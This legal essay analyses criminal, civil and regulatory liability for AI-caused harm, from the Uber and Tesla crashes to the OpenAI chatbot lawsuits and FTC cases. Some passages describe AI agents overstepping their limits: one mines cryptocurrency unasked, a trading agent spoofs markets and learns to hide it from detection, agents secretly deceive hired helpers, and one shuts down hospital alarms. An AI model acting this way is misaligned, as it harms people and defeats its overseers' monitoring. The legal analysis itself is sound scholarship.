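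They reject the excuse by comparing it to that of a zoo manager who lets a tiger out of its cage. He cannot defend himself by saying that tigers are wild and nobody can control them, because that danger is the reason he had to be careful. But they also think it would be disproportionate to hold everyone liable for everything, since people benefit from AI.

The tiger example is a good answer to a developer who blames the machine, but it does not help decide how much care is enough. The manager had no good reason to let the tiger out, and everybody knows that tigers are dangerous. A company that puts a self-driving car on the road does have a good reason, and the car may be safer than a human driver.

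Gless and Peralta Gutiérrez suggest that states could limit criminal liability to people who ignored state-of-the-art standards or did not take reasonable measures to control the risk. They also discuss an exemption for risks that society accepts, such as a useful chatbot that gives false and possibly defamatory information once in 10,000 uses. The example needs to specify how often the chatbot is used and what its errors concern. A chatbot that answers 100 million questions a day would make 10,000 such errors daily, and errors about criminal records could do far more harm than errors about film trivia.

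A limit based on current practice would improve fair notice, because developers could compare their precautions with those of other careful companies before a release. A dangerous shortcut could become normal if every company in the industry took it, but courts could still condemn the practice under the requirement of reasonable measures.

Courts would also have to judge developers by the standards of the time when they acted. A jury in 2029 that judges a product released in 2026 should ask what careful developers did in 2026. If it applied the standards of 2029, it would punish the developer for breaching a duty that nobody had recognised when the product was released. That would be very close to retroactive punishment, even though the offence already existed.

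### Two fatal crashes

Prosecutors have already brought negligence charges over cars that partly drove themselves. On 18 March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a dark street in Tempe, Arizona, with her bicycle. The car's system detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash but failed to identify her or determine that she was in its path. Uber had disabled the automatic emergency braking to "reduce the potential for erratic behavior", according to Fortune (2019), and relied on a human safety driver to step in. The driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was looking down. The authorities said she was streaming a television show, while her lawyers said she was checking a work messaging program.

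Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, which in Arizona means recklessly exposing someone to a substantial risk of imminent death or injury. A judge gave her three years of supervised probation. NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023) reports that federal investigators found her inattention was the main cause of the crash. They also blamed Uber's poor safety procedures and weak supervision of its drivers. Her lawyer argued that Uber should have put a second employee in the car.

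Uber itself faced no charges. The local county attorney's office had worked with Uber on a safety campaign, so a prosecutor from another county reviewed the case. In March 2019 she announced that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for the company. The law firm Jones Day (2019) notes that her office gave no further explanation. The prosecutor may have thought that Vasquez's inattention broke the link between Uber's decisions and the death, or that Uber's failings were not serious enough to be criminal. Foreseeability was probably not the obstacle, because Uber employed safety drivers to stop its test cars from hitting people.

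The other case began on 29 December 2019 in Gardena, California. Kevin Aziz Riad was using Autopilot in a Tesla Model S. Autopilot can steer and control speed, but the driver is supposed to keep watching the road. The car left a freeway, ran a red light at 74 miles per hour and hit a Honda Civic, killing Gilberto Alcazar Lopez and Maria Guadalupe Nieves-Lopez. Prosecutors charged Riad with two counts of vehicular manslaughter. Krisher and Dazio (2022) reported that he appeared to be the first person in the United States to face a felony charge over a fatal crash involving a partially automated driving system.

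Riad pleaded no contest, accepting conviction without admitting guilt. He faced more than seven years in prison but received probation, with 90 days of house arrest and 100 hours of community service, according to Autobody News' *Tesla Driver in Fatal Model S Crash in CA Gets Probation*. Carrier Management (2023) reported that Alcazar Lopez's widow blamed both Riad and Tesla and thought the sentence too lenient.

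Prosecutors did not charge Tesla. In December 2023 the company recalled more than two million cars to fix a defective system meant to keep drivers attentive while using Autopilot, according to Fortune (2023). The recall is weak evidence of what Tesla knew when Riad crashed four years earlier. A fatal Autopilot crash in Florida in 2016 would be better evidence, because Tesla already knew about it by then. California can convict a company of manslaughter, and in 2020 the electricity company PG&E pleaded guilty to 84 counts over a wildfire. To convict Tesla, prosecutors would have had to prove that it was grossly careless and that its carelessness helped cause the two deaths.

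In both cases prosecutors charged the person in the driving seat and not the company. The drivers' duty to watch the road was easy to explain to a jury. Proving a company's negligence would have required evidence about engineering, supervision and what other companies did. Because both drivers made deals, no court had to rule on how much care a developer owes. Two cases are too few to show how prosecutors generally behave, but they suggest that prosecutors may lack their easiest defendant when no human is supervising the machine.

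### Easy, medium and hard cases

Nerantzi and Sartor (2025), in *Crimes without criminals*, divide harms caused by AI into easy, medium and hard cases, and argue that only the hard ones leave a culpability gap. In an easy case, someone deliberately uses AI to commit a crime, as Michael Smith did with his streaming bots. In a hard case, no human planned the harm or could have foreseen it. In a medium case, nobody planned the harm but somebody should have foreseen it, and crimes of negligence are designed for such cases.

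The main example of a hard case in *'Hard AI Crime'* (Nerantzi and Sartor, 2024) comes from financial trading. Navinder Sarao, a trader in Britain, used a program to place orders that he intended to cancel. This trick, called spoofing, misleads other traders about how many people want to buy or sell. After the US stock market briefly crashed in 2010, investigators traced the program's orders to him. Suppose instead that a firm tells an AI agent only to make as much profit as possible, and the agent learns on its own to spoof because it is profitable. EU law requires states to criminalise intentional market manipulation, but the firm did not intend any manipulation, and an AI agent cannot be guilty of a crime.

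Prosecutors may not be able to rely on negligence even if the firm was careless, because most economic crimes require intent, and proof of negligence does not establish it. Legislatures would have to create an offence of careless market manipulation, which could apply only to later conduct.

One response to hard cases is to treat the decision to use an unpredictable agent as the fault. Nerantzi and Sartor accept that anyone can foresee, in the abstract, that an agent might do something harmful, but they think punishing people on this basis comes close to punishing them without fault. They propose to leave blame aside and deter the agent instead. An agent that chooses whatever has the highest expected payoff will avoid spoofing if its calculations include a large enough penalty. A related project at the Max Planck Institute, described in the institute's *AI Crime*, would punish only people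 who fail to build in such a mechanism or who delegate carelessly to an agent.

This could work for agents that calculate this way, but the penalty has to depend on something the designers can measure. If the penalty depends on getting caught, an agent may learn to hide its spoofing instead of stopping.

Hard cases should also become rarer as people learn more about AI agents. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) describes an Alibaba agent that began mining cryptocurrency during training without being asked. Another agent published an attack on a programmer who had rejected its code. After reports like these, a firm will find it harder to argue that nobody could have expected an agent to break rules while pursuing a goal. Spoofing by an AI agent might have been unforeseeable the first time a firm's agent did it, but foreseeable a year later.

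### AI agents that hire people

Krook is mainly concerned that AI agents can now pay people to do physical tasks, through freelance websites or a platform called RentAHuman. An agent planning a terrorist attack could ask one person to buy fertiliser, another to buy a backpack and a third to rent storage space. Each errand is legal, and none of the helpers needs to know about the others.

The law has long punished people who commit crimes through someone who doesn't know what they are doing. In a sixteenth-century English case, Saunders gave his wife a poisoned apple, and she unknowingly passed it to their child, who died. Saunders was guilty of murder, and lawyers call the wife an innocent agent. The same reasoning applies if a user tells an AI agent to plan an attack. It doesn't apply if the user gave a lawful instruction, such as "make me lots of money", and the agent set up a criminal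 scheme by itself, because no guilty human used the agent to commit the crime.

A reader of *The threat of AI crimes are under appreciated*, Krook's own summary of the argument, doubted that an agent could keep its helpers ignorant without first reasoning about why it needed to deceive them. If the reader is right, a developer who monitors the agent's reasoning might notice the plan before anyone is hurt. A developer with records of that reasoning would also find it harder to claim ignorance.

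Krook considers five scenarios, each with a user, an AI agent, a developer and a hired helper, and asks who would be liable. Of the twenty answers, one is a clear yes, for the user who orders a crime. Ten depend on what the person knew, intended or neglected, and nine are no. This count makes the gap in liability look larger than it is, because five of the nine are for the AI agent, which no court could convict anyway, and a crime goes unpunished only if no human involved is liable. In most of the scenarios at least one person might be guilty, but that person could be a helper who suspected something and asked no questions, while the developer who profited from the agent goes unpunished.

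Krook proposes closing the gap with strict liability, meaning guilt without proof of fault. It would apply to users and helpers who take risks that are common knowledge, and to developers in some cases of public harm. This seems too harsh on the helpers, because a court could convict someone who bought a backpack for a stranger and honestly believed the errand was harmless.

### One death and three developers

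Suppose a company sells an AI agent that manages computer systems, and an English hospital tells the agent to free up server capacity. Overnight, the agent shuts down the program that sends heart monitor alarms to nurses, and a patient dies whom the nurses would have saved. Gross negligence manslaughter was already a crime, so the outcome of a prosecution depends mainly on what the company knew when it released the agent.

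If the company ran the usual tests and found no problem, and no researcher or customer had reported anything similar, the death was not foreseeable in the way that manslaughter requires, so a jury should acquit. Prosecutors might instead ask why the hospital let a new agent control its alarm system. If the company had run no tests, its conduct would look much worse, but under *Rose* it would probably still avoid a manslaughter conviction, because nothing had suggested an obvious risk of death.

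Three months before the release, a research institute published a report that agents built on the same model sometimes switched off safety programs when told to free up capacity. Nobody at the company read it, but that is no defence, because negligence does not require the defendant to have noticed the danger. *Rose* is also less useful to the company, because the warning was available before the company decided how to test the agent.

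Ordinary negligence would be fairly easy to prove, but gross negligence would depend on the warning. An urgent alert sent to every company using the model would be stronger evidence than one paper among thousands. A warning about hospital alarms would also be much stronger evidence than one about office software, because the prosecution has to prove an obvious risk of death.

**The company had its own test results.** The agent shut down the alarm program in 6 of 200 test runs, and a tester warned the managers in writing that a patient could die. The managers released the agent on schedule without changing it. The prosecution's case is strongest here because the managers knew of the danger and ignored it. A jury could find them both grossly negligent and reckless.

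The managers might instead have added an instruction not to close medical programs, without checking whether the agent obeyed. They would then resemble the people in *Prentice* who recognised a risk and dealt with it extremely badly. But if they had fixed the fault and run another thousand tests without a failure, a jury would probably acquit them, even though they knew more about the danger than the company that missed the published warning.

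Knowledge inside a company is often scattered. A tester may have understood the danger while the manager who approved the release never saw the tester's message about it. Prosecutors who charge an individual must prove that person's own gross negligence. They can charge the company under the Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007 over the way it organised its work, but they must show that senior managers played a substantial part in the failure.

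Suppose the agent had overheated and destroyed the hospital's servers without hurting anyone. Manslaughter would no longer apply, and the English offence of criminal damage requires intent or recklessness. Prosecutors would have a realistic case only if the company's tests had revealed a danger to the equipment and managers had ignored it. Otherwise the hospital would have to sue for compensation.

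## Can civil liability reach back where punishment cannot?

A hospital that loses its servers to an AI agent can sue the company that sold the agent, and a court can award compensation even if no earlier case or statute dealt with AI agents. American legislatures can also pass civil laws that apply to harm that has already happened. In 1798, Justice Chase read the Ex Post Facto Clauses as covering only punishment, so on his reading, whether such a law can reach past harm depends on whether courts regard it as punishment.

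### Where American courts draw the line

The leading case is *Smith v. Doe* (2003). In 1994, Alaska passed a law requiring sex offenders to register with the authorities, and the state published much of the register on the internet. The law applied to people who had committed their crimes years earlier, and two of them sued, arguing that it added to their punishment.

The US Supreme Court ruled against them six to three, using a two-step test. A court first asks whether the legislature intended to punish. It looks at what the legislature called the measure, whether it put the measure in the criminal or civil code, and what procedures it chose. If the legislature meant to punish, the ban applies. If it meant to create a civil scheme, the challenger can still win, but only with "the clearest proof" that the law is so punitive in purpose or effect that it counts as punishment despite its civil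 label. Courts then consider, for example, whether the measure restrains people and whether it is excessive for its stated purpose. The majority thought that Alaska wanted to inform the public and that the shame of being listed was a side effect.

This test favours legislatures, because they choose the label and the challenger then has to meet a very demanding standard of proof.

### The bank robber's debt

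*Ellingburg v. United States* (2026) reached the opposite result. Holsey Ellingburg robbed a bank in 1995. The law then allowed a judge to order him to repay the bank, and the debt would expire twenty years after the judgment. In April 1996, before his sentencing, Congress made repayment compulsory for certain crimes and extended the debt until twenty years after the offender's release from prison, if that was later. A court sentenced Ellingburg to 322 months and ordered him to pay $7,567.25.

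He left prison in 2022, having paid $2,154. A year later his parole officer told him that with interest he owed $13,476 and had to pay $100 a month. Under the old law the debt would have ended in 2016.

Ellingburg sued without a lawyer. The federal appeals court for the Eighth Circuit rejected his claim because it considered restitution mainly a way to compensate victims. When the case reached the U.S. Supreme Court, the government agreed with him that restitution was punishment, so the justices appointed an outside lawyer to defend the lower court's ruling.

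The US Supreme Court ruled unanimously for Ellingburg on 20 January 2026. Congress had labelled restitution a "penalty" and placed it in the federal criminal code. A judge can order it only when sentencing a convicted defendant, who may go to prison for not paying. The government is the other party at sentencing, and victims can neither start the process nor settle it. The justices held that an intention to punish is enough for restitution to count as punishment, even though Congress also wanted to compensate victims.

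Ellingburg may still have to pay, because the justices left the lower court to decide whether a longer payment period increases the punishment at all. Most appeals courts that have considered this question think it does not. The result was unsurprising once the government had conceded the point, and the law professor Ronald Mann writes in *Justices hold that restitution requirements imposed on federal convicts can't be ratcheted* that he expects the decision to "sink more or less without a trace". The decision is nevertheless a useful guide for a legislature that wants AI companies to compensate past victims, because the justices said a restitution statute can still be civil. Such a law would be safer if it let victims bring and settle their own claims and did not depend on a conviction.

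### What a wider ban would mean for AI statutes

Justice Thomas, joined by Justice Neil Gorsuch, agreed with the result but wanted to replace the test. In his Supreme Court concurrence, he counts twelve factors across the test's two steps and argues that a legislature can manipulate most of them. For example, a legislature might impose a retroactive $10,000 fine for drinking coffee if it called the fine civil, put it in the civil code and let a health agency collect it.

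According to Thomas, lawyers in 1798 understood a crime as any public wrong, meaning an injury to the community that the government pursued in its own name. They understood punishment as any coercive penalty for such a wrong. Judges would therefore usually need to ask only who enforces the law. The ban applies when the government does so to redress an injury to the public, but not when injured people sue over their own losses. Thomas would apply the ban to civil fines, agency enforcement and even speeding tickets.

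California's 2025 statute on the most advanced AI models lets the state's attorney general seek civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Suppose the legislature raised the maximum to $50 million in 2027 and applied it to violations from 2026. To challenge the increase under the present test, a company would need the clearest proof that the penalty was really punishment. Under Thomas's test, the increase would be unconstitutional for the earlier violations. His test would not affect penalties for later violations or claims by people the company had injured.

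Thomas's view has merit, because a company that owes the state $50 million can make the same complaint about lack of warning whatever the legislature calls the payment. But who enforces a law doesn't always show whether it punishes, since private plaintiffs can win *punitive damages*, which go beyond compensation and are meant to punish and deter. For now, only two justices have endorsed the wider ban, so legislatures have more freedom with civil penalties than with criminal ones.

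### Why negligence suits can reach new harms

Judges applied new civil duties to past conduct long before AI. In March 1928 two tugs, one of them the *T.J. Hooper*, were towing coal barges up the American east coast when a storm sank the barges. Radio broadcasts had warned of the weather, but neither tug had a working receiver. No statute required receivers, and most tug owners did not supply them. In 1932 a federal appeals court held the owner liable anyway. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that an entire industry can be too slow to adopt a new device, and that courts ultimately decide what reasonable care requires.

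A prosecutor could not have treated the missing radio as a crime under a duty that a court announced four years later, but applying a new duty to past conduct is ordinary in civil cases. Hornstein (2011) observes in *Resiliency, Adaptation, and the Upsides of Ex Post Lawmaking* that common-law courts regularly apply newly announced principles to the dispute before them.

One reason to accept this in civil cases is that the loss has already happened and somebody must bear it. If the court had rejected the claim, the barge and cargo owners would have borne the storm losses. In a criminal case, an acquittal does not shift the punishment to the victim. The argument is strongest when damages match the loss and weaker when they exceed it. It also does little to answer the objection that a defendant could not have known what a court would later expect.

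Victims can also sue under *product liability*, which makes a manufacturer pay for injuries from a defective product. A product may be defective because its design is unsafe or it lacks an adequate warning. Under strict product liability, the victim need not prove that the manufacturer was careless. These rules generally apply to products and not services, so whether a chatbot is a product or a service has become important.

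### The chatbot lawsuits

The first major test was *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. A Florida mother sued the company behind Character.AI, an app for chatting with invented characters, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. According to George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026), the company argued that the chatbot's words were protected speech, that product liability did not apply to a service or to "intangible content and ideas", and that it had breached no recognised duty.

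In May 2025 a federal judge allowed most of the claims to proceed. She treated the app as a product where the claims concerned specific design features, and declined to hold at that stage that the chatbot's output was protected speech. Such a claim can therefore get past the first stage under existing law. But the parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before a jury had decided whether the app caused the death or an appeal court had reviewed the judge's reasoning.

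Far more suits are pending against OpenAI. In February 2026, the San Francisco Superior Court's order in *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) brought together cases from different California courts. The National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) puts the number at twelve. The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions or endorsed suicidal thoughts, and that OpenAI released it without enough safety testing. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) quotes the plaintiffs' breakdown of eight of the cases. Five of the eight concern the deaths of people aged 16 to 48, and four rely on *negligence per se*, under which breaking a safety statute counts as negligence.

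The order did not decide whether OpenAI is liable, as Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* notes. By 1 December 2026 the group had grown to 33 suits, and whether ChatGPT is a product or a service remained a central dispute, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). OpenAI says it is a service. A federal case over a murder-suicide is proceeding separately because a judge refused in April to pause it for the state litigation, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026).

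Other plaintiffs blame OpenAI for what a user did to someone else. A woman has sued the company on behalf of a victim of the Florida State University shooting. OpenAI replied that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The main obstacle for Florida's prosecutors is having to prove that OpenAI wanted the shooting to happen. The plaintiff does not have to prove this, but negligence still requires that the harm was foreseeable.

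That defence may be harder to make in another set of cases. In February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Seven lawsuits allege that OpenAI's automated monitoring had flagged the killer's account in June 2025, according to the plaintiffs' law firm, Edelson PC (2026). If that is true, the company had some warning about this user, though a court would still have to decide whether the warning was clear enough to require action.

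The same firm represents a woman who says her former boyfriend used ChatGPT to plan threats against her. Edelson PC's complaint, *Jane Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026), includes a claim for *negligent entrustment*, the old tort of giving something dangerous to a person likely to misuse it, such as lending a car to a drunk driver. OpenAI had suspended the man's account the day before she sued. Within days, a judge ordered the company to keep the account blocked and hand over his chat logs, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*. Civil courts can sometimes act before an injury occurs, at least when one identifiable person faces a specific threat.

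OpenAI's argument that it had no duty to warn is the closest these cases come to a legality objection. A criminal charge would normally fail if no such duty existed when the company acted, but a civil court could recognise the duty for the first time and apply it to the 2025 shooting.

State governments have also sued OpenAI, starting with Florida in June 2026 and followed by eight more states on 14 October. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), the states mainly allege that OpenAI called its products safe when they were harmful. States usually bring such claims under consumer protection statutes, many of which allow civil penalties. Thomas's wider ban would not stop them from applying statutes that were already in force when OpenAI made the statements.

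### Statutes that reach back openly

A legislature can pass a civil statute that applies to past conduct without waiting for judges to develop the law. But American courts will assume that the statute applies only to future conduct unless the legislature clearly says otherwise.

That presumption comes from *Landgraf v. USI Film Products* (1994). Barbara Landgraf left her job at a Texas factory in 1986 after a co-worker sexually harassed her. Federal law then offered victims remedies such as back pay but no damages for the harassment itself. Congress added compensatory and punitive damages in 1991, while her appeal was pending. The Supreme Court held that she could not claim them, because Congress had not clearly applied the new remedies to earlier conduct. The presumption covers any statute that would increase liability for past acts or impose new duties on completed transactions.

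If Congress does speak clearly, a court applies a lenient test to decide whether the law violates due process. In *Usery v. Turner Elkhorn Mining Co.* (1976), the Supreme Court upheld a law that made coal companies pay benefits to miners with black lung disease, including miners who had left the industry before Congress passed it. The Court found the law a rational way to spread the cost of the disease to companies that had profited from the miners' work. According to a passage quoted by Hornstein, a challenger must show that the legislature acted "in an arbitrary and irrational way".

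Coal companies had more success in *Eastern Enterprises v. Apfel* (1998). A 1992 statute required Eastern to help pay for the health care of more than 1,000 retired miners who had once worked for it. Eastern had moved its coal business into a subsidiary in 1965, before the industry made the agreements that led retirees to expect lifetime benefits. The total bill was perhaps $50 million to $100 million. Five justices held that Congress could not make Eastern pay, but they disagreed about why. Four thought the law took Eastern's property without compensation, because the burden was severe, unforeseeable and out of proportion to what the company had done. Justice Anthony Kennedy thought the law violated due process. The four dissenters would have upheld it.

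The most ambitious American example is the Superfund law of 1980, which makes companies pay to clean up toxic waste. A company can owe the full cost of cleaning up a site even if it was careful, others dumped there too, and the dumping was legal at the time. In 1971 a Missouri chemical company arranged for about 85 drums of waste to be buried on a farm. A federal appeals court held in 1986 that Congress could make the company pay for the clean-up. The statute does not explicitly say that it covers earlier dumping, but appeals courts have concluded that Congress meant it to, since its main purpose was to clean up old sites. They have continued to uphold this retroactive liability since *Eastern Enterprises*.

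### Would a similar law for AI survive?

Suppose Congress creates a fund in 2029 for people whom chatbots injured between 2023 and 2028, and charges each developer for the injuries its own products caused. A court would probably uphold the law. It would state clearly that it covers past harm, which would satisfy *Landgraf*, and, like the black lung statute, it would make companies pay for injuries connected with a business from which they had profited.

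The developers would have a stronger case if Congress made them pay for harm from chatbots they had sold to another company years before, or set each developer's share by its present wealth, regardless of who caused the injuries. Those features would make the law more like the one in *Eastern Enterprises*.

Congress's reasons for making liability retroactive would also matter. In *Turner Elkhorn*, the Supreme Court said it would hesitate to approve retroactive liability based on deterrence or blame, since a new law cannot deter past conduct. In *Landgraf*, it warned that retroactive punitive damages would raise a serious constitutional question. The law would therefore be safest if it only compensated those harmed, even though public anger at the developers might persuade Congress to pass it.

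Retroactive civil liability can be constitutional and still be unfair. In a letter quoted by Hornstein, Thomas Jefferson wrote that retroactive laws are "against natural right" even in civil cases. An AI developer sets its prices, buys insurance and chooses its precautions based on the law in force at the time. It cannot go back and charge its 2024 customers more to cover a liability that Congress creates in 2029.

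A related objection is that investors who think Congress may later impose liability for past conduct will want higher returns or put their money elsewhere. A large developer might survive an unexpected liability that would ruin a small one. A careful company would also have as much to fear as a careless one unless the law distinguished between them.

The opposite view is that some uncertainty is useful. Hornstein defends retroactive civil laws in two situations, when something unforeseen happens and when companies find new ways to defeat the purpose of a rule while obeying its wording. The argument for the second is persuasive when applied to AI companies, which would have less reason to look for loopholes if a legislature might close them retroactively. The argument for the first is weaker as a claim about incentives. If nobody could have foreseen an injury, the prospect of a later law would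 not have led anyone to prevent it. The better justification there is that the victims need compensation and the developer earned money from the product.

### Europe's fixed starting date

The European Union instead updated its product liability law for future products. Its 1985 directive defined products as movable goods and named electricity, which left lawyers arguing about whether it covered software. The new Product Liability Directive, adopted in October 2024, expressly covers software, including AI systems. It exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity.

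A victim must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between the two, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A court can presume the defect or the causal link if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the victim shows that it is likely. The damage can include medically recognised psychological harm, so a claim like those against OpenAI would be possible in principle.

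The directive applies only to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Someone injured in 2027 by a chatbot that went on sale in November 2026 would normally have to rely on the old directive or on national law, such as negligence. But if a developer releases an update in 2027 that substantially modifies the chatbot, the modified version counts as newly placed on the market.

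This approach gave developers more than two years' notice to insure against the new liability or change their products. It disadvantages people injured by earlier systems, who must still argue that software is a product. Even under the new directive, developers can usually escape liability by proving that scientific and technical knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect, although member states may remove that defence.

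### Damages for near-catastrophes

All these laws assume that the company can pay after the harm occurs. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, the American law professor Gabriel Weil (2024) considers disasters so large that no company could pay for them or no court would be left to hear the claim. The threat of ordinary damages gives a developer too little reason to prevent such a disaster, because the developer can lose no more than it owns.

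Weil proposes punitive damages when an AI system causes a smaller accident that could easily have been a catastrophe. Suppose releasing a system carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of a disaster costing $10 trillion. The expected cost is $10 billion, and the developer would bear almost none of it. Suppose also a 1 in 10 chance that the same fault will first cause a minor accident. If a court would award $100 billion in punitive damages after that accident, the developer faces an expected cost of $10 billion before release, equal to the risk it imposes on others, and so has a financial reason to spend heavily on safety.

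Weil would also make developers of advanced AI strictly liable for some harms and require them to carry insurance. Without insurance, a $100 billion award might deter a company worth $5 billion no more than a $5 billion award would.

American law presents serious obstacles to Weil's proposal. Courts normally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, but Weil would allow them without either. A statute could change that rule, but not the constitutional limits on the size of awards. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) the Supreme Court said that few awards of ten or more times the compensation would satisfy due process. If the minor accident caused $10 million in damage, Weil's award would be 10,000 times the compensation. The justices have allowed courts to consider harm that nearly happened. But in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007) they barred juries from punishing a company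 for harm to people outside the case, who would include nearly all the potential victims of an averted catastrophe.

The award also depends on numbers that nobody can measure well. If the chance of disaster were 1 in 100,000 instead of 1 in 1,000, the correct award in the example would fall from $100 billion to $1 billion, and expert witnesses could easily disagree by that much. A developer facing such a penalty would also have a strong reason to hide evidence that an accident came close to being much worse.

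Several writers prefer other arrangements. Cristian Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, proposes a compulsory government scheme that charges developers a fee in advance, based on experts' estimates of the risk. The estimates would still be uncertain, but developers would know the fee before they acted, and the scheme would not depend on a near miss. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, see a useful role for tort law but do not consider it a substitute for regulation. Dean Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes nearly the opposite of Weil's approach. His framework would protect developers from tort claims over their customers' misuse if they met the standards of a certified private body.

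Weil's proposal would not be retroactive if a legislature enacted it before any near miss, and developers could then consider it when deciding whether to release a system. If a court first adopted it after an accident, the developer would owe an enormous penalty without precedent. The Ex Post Facto Clauses would not apply, because a private plaintiff would collect the money, but the developer could still argue that it had lacked fair notice. The Supreme Court has relied partly on fair notice in limiting punitive damages, beginning with *BMW v. Gore* in 1996.

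## Can regulators fine firms under broad standards?

Fair notice also limits regulators, some of whom enforce standards broader than almost any criminal law. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main consumer protection agency in the United States, enforces section 5 of a 1914 statute. Since 1938 the section has banned "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. It does not mention data security, facial recognition or AI, but the commission has applied it to all three.

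Congress chose the broad wording deliberately. In 1914 a Senate committee considered listing the forbidden practices, but thought businesses could always invent new ones. Buell makes a similar argument about fraud. Since 1994, a practice has counted as unfair under the statute only if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury, consumers cannot reasonably avoid that injury, and benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it.

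Suppose a company sells an AI agent that negotiates phone contracts. The agent often signs customers up for the wrong one, and no rule mentions such agents. FTC staff investigate, and the commissioners vote on whether to file a complaint that the practice is unfair. An administrative judge inside the agency or a federal judge can hear the case, but many companies settle by accepting an order that may bind them for twenty years. This company would call the complaint retroactive rulemaking, because it learns from the complaint that it should have tested the agent more thoroughly, and the commission applies that requirement to contracts the agent signed last year.

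In *SEC v. Chenery* (1947), the Supreme Court allowed agencies to make law by deciding individual cases. It reasoned that the first decision on any new point is retroactive, whether a court or an agency makes it, and that the unfairness of this must be weighed against the harm of defeating the statute's purpose.

The company would probably not have to pay a fine. The FTC can seek civil penalties from a company that knowingly violates one of its detailed rules or disobeys an order, but usually not for a first breach of section 5 itself. The appeals judge Gerald Tjoflat wrote in *Labmd, Inc. v. Fed. Trade Comm'n* (2018) that a rule or a decided case in effect becomes an addendum to the statute, and that a company violating an order at the time faced up to $41,484 per violation or per day. Some other American regulators can fine for a first breach, as the Federal Communications Commission did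 over the Biden robocalls.

### How much notice is enough?

Hackers broke into the computers of the hotel group Wyndham three times in 2008 and 2009 and took payment card details of more than 619,000 customers. The FTC sued in 2012, alleging that Wyndham's poor security was unfair. Wyndham replied that nobody had told it what security the law required.

A federal appeals court rejected this defence in *FTC v. Wyndham* (2015), holding that the notice a company is owed depends on who interprets the law. If a court defers to an agency's interpretation, the company must be able to know that interpretation with "ascertainable certainty". Agencies can choose any reasonable reading, and their choice may change with the president. If the court interprets the statute itself, the company only needs to have been able to foresee that a court might find its conduct unlawful. The judges applied this lower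 standard because Wyndham had argued that the FTC had issued no interpretation deserving deference.

According to the FTC's complaint, Wyndham had no firewall at critical points in its network, left some customer files unencrypted and let some hotels keep factory-set passwords. The FTC had published a guide in 2007 that advised against many of these practices. The judges thought that, after the second break-in, Wyndham should have known that a court could find its security inadequate. They conceded that the FTC's earlier settlements did little to clarify what the statute specifically required.

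In 2024 the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' interpretations of ambiguous statutes. The ruling was a defeat for regulators, but under the reasoning in *Wyndham* it should also make it harder for companies to claim they lacked notice, because more cases will fall under the lower standard for notice.

A company has a much better defence if the regulator changed its policy after the conduct. In 2003 the television network ABC showed an actress's bare buttocks for about seven seconds. At the time, the Federal Communications Commission counted brevity strongly in a broadcaster's favour. It adopted a stricter policy in 2004 and later fined ABC stations nearly $1.24 million. The Supreme Court set the penalties aside in *FCC v. Fox* (2012) for lack of fair notice.

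Companies can also win if the *order* is too vague. At LabMD, a small cancer-testing laboratory, a file-sharing program installed against company policy exposed a file with personal details of 9,300 people. The FTC ordered LabMD to set up a "reasonably designed" data security programme.

The appeals court assumed that LabMD's carelessness was unfair but struck down the order. Judge Tjoflat imagined a later hearing at which the FTC complains that LabMD has not adopted some security measure. The FTC's expert says a reasonable programme needs it, and LabMD's equally qualified expert disagrees. The judge cannot tell from the order who is right, yet LabMD could face a large penalty for guessing wrong. Debevoise's *LabMD Beats FTC in Cybersecurity Appeal* (2018) pointed out that most of the FTC's data security settlements contained similar wording.

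Together, the two rulings allow the FTC to enforce a vague statute against past conduct, but require its orders about a company's future conduct to be specific. Requiring precision in the orders is sensible because the fines are for disobeying them. It is less helpful to a company that has to decide today how thoroughly to test a new AI product.

### Facial recognition at Rite Aid

From 2012 to 2020 the pharmacy chain Rite Aid used facial recognition in hundreds of stores to detect people it suspected of shoplifting or other wrongdoing. The system compared customers' faces with a database of tens of thousands of people. When it found a match, it alerted employees, usually with an instruction to approach the person and ask them to leave.

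The FTC (2023) alleged in its complaint that thousands of these alerts were wrong. In five days, a single image produced more than 900 alerts in over 130 stores across the country. In one store, employees called the police on a Black woman after the system matched her with a picture of what they described as "a white lady with blonde hair". In another, an employee searched an 11-year-old girl.

The FTC argued that Rite Aid had injured customers by using facial recognition without reasonable precautions, not that the technology was unlawful in itself. The company had not tested the system's accuracy, and one supplier had expressly declined in its contract to vouch for it. Many of the pictures were of poor quality. An internal presentation in favour of expanding the programme listed only one risk, "media attention and customer acceptance". Customers could not easily avoid the harm, because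 Rite Aid did not tell them about the cameras.

Rite Aid settled in December 2023 and was not fined. According to the FTC's *Rite Aid Banned from Using AI Facial Recognition* (2023), the order bans the company from using facial recognition for surveillance for five years and requires it to delete the images and any algorithms developed from them. The Record reported that Rite Aid called the system a "pilot program" and said it had stopped using it before the investigation began.

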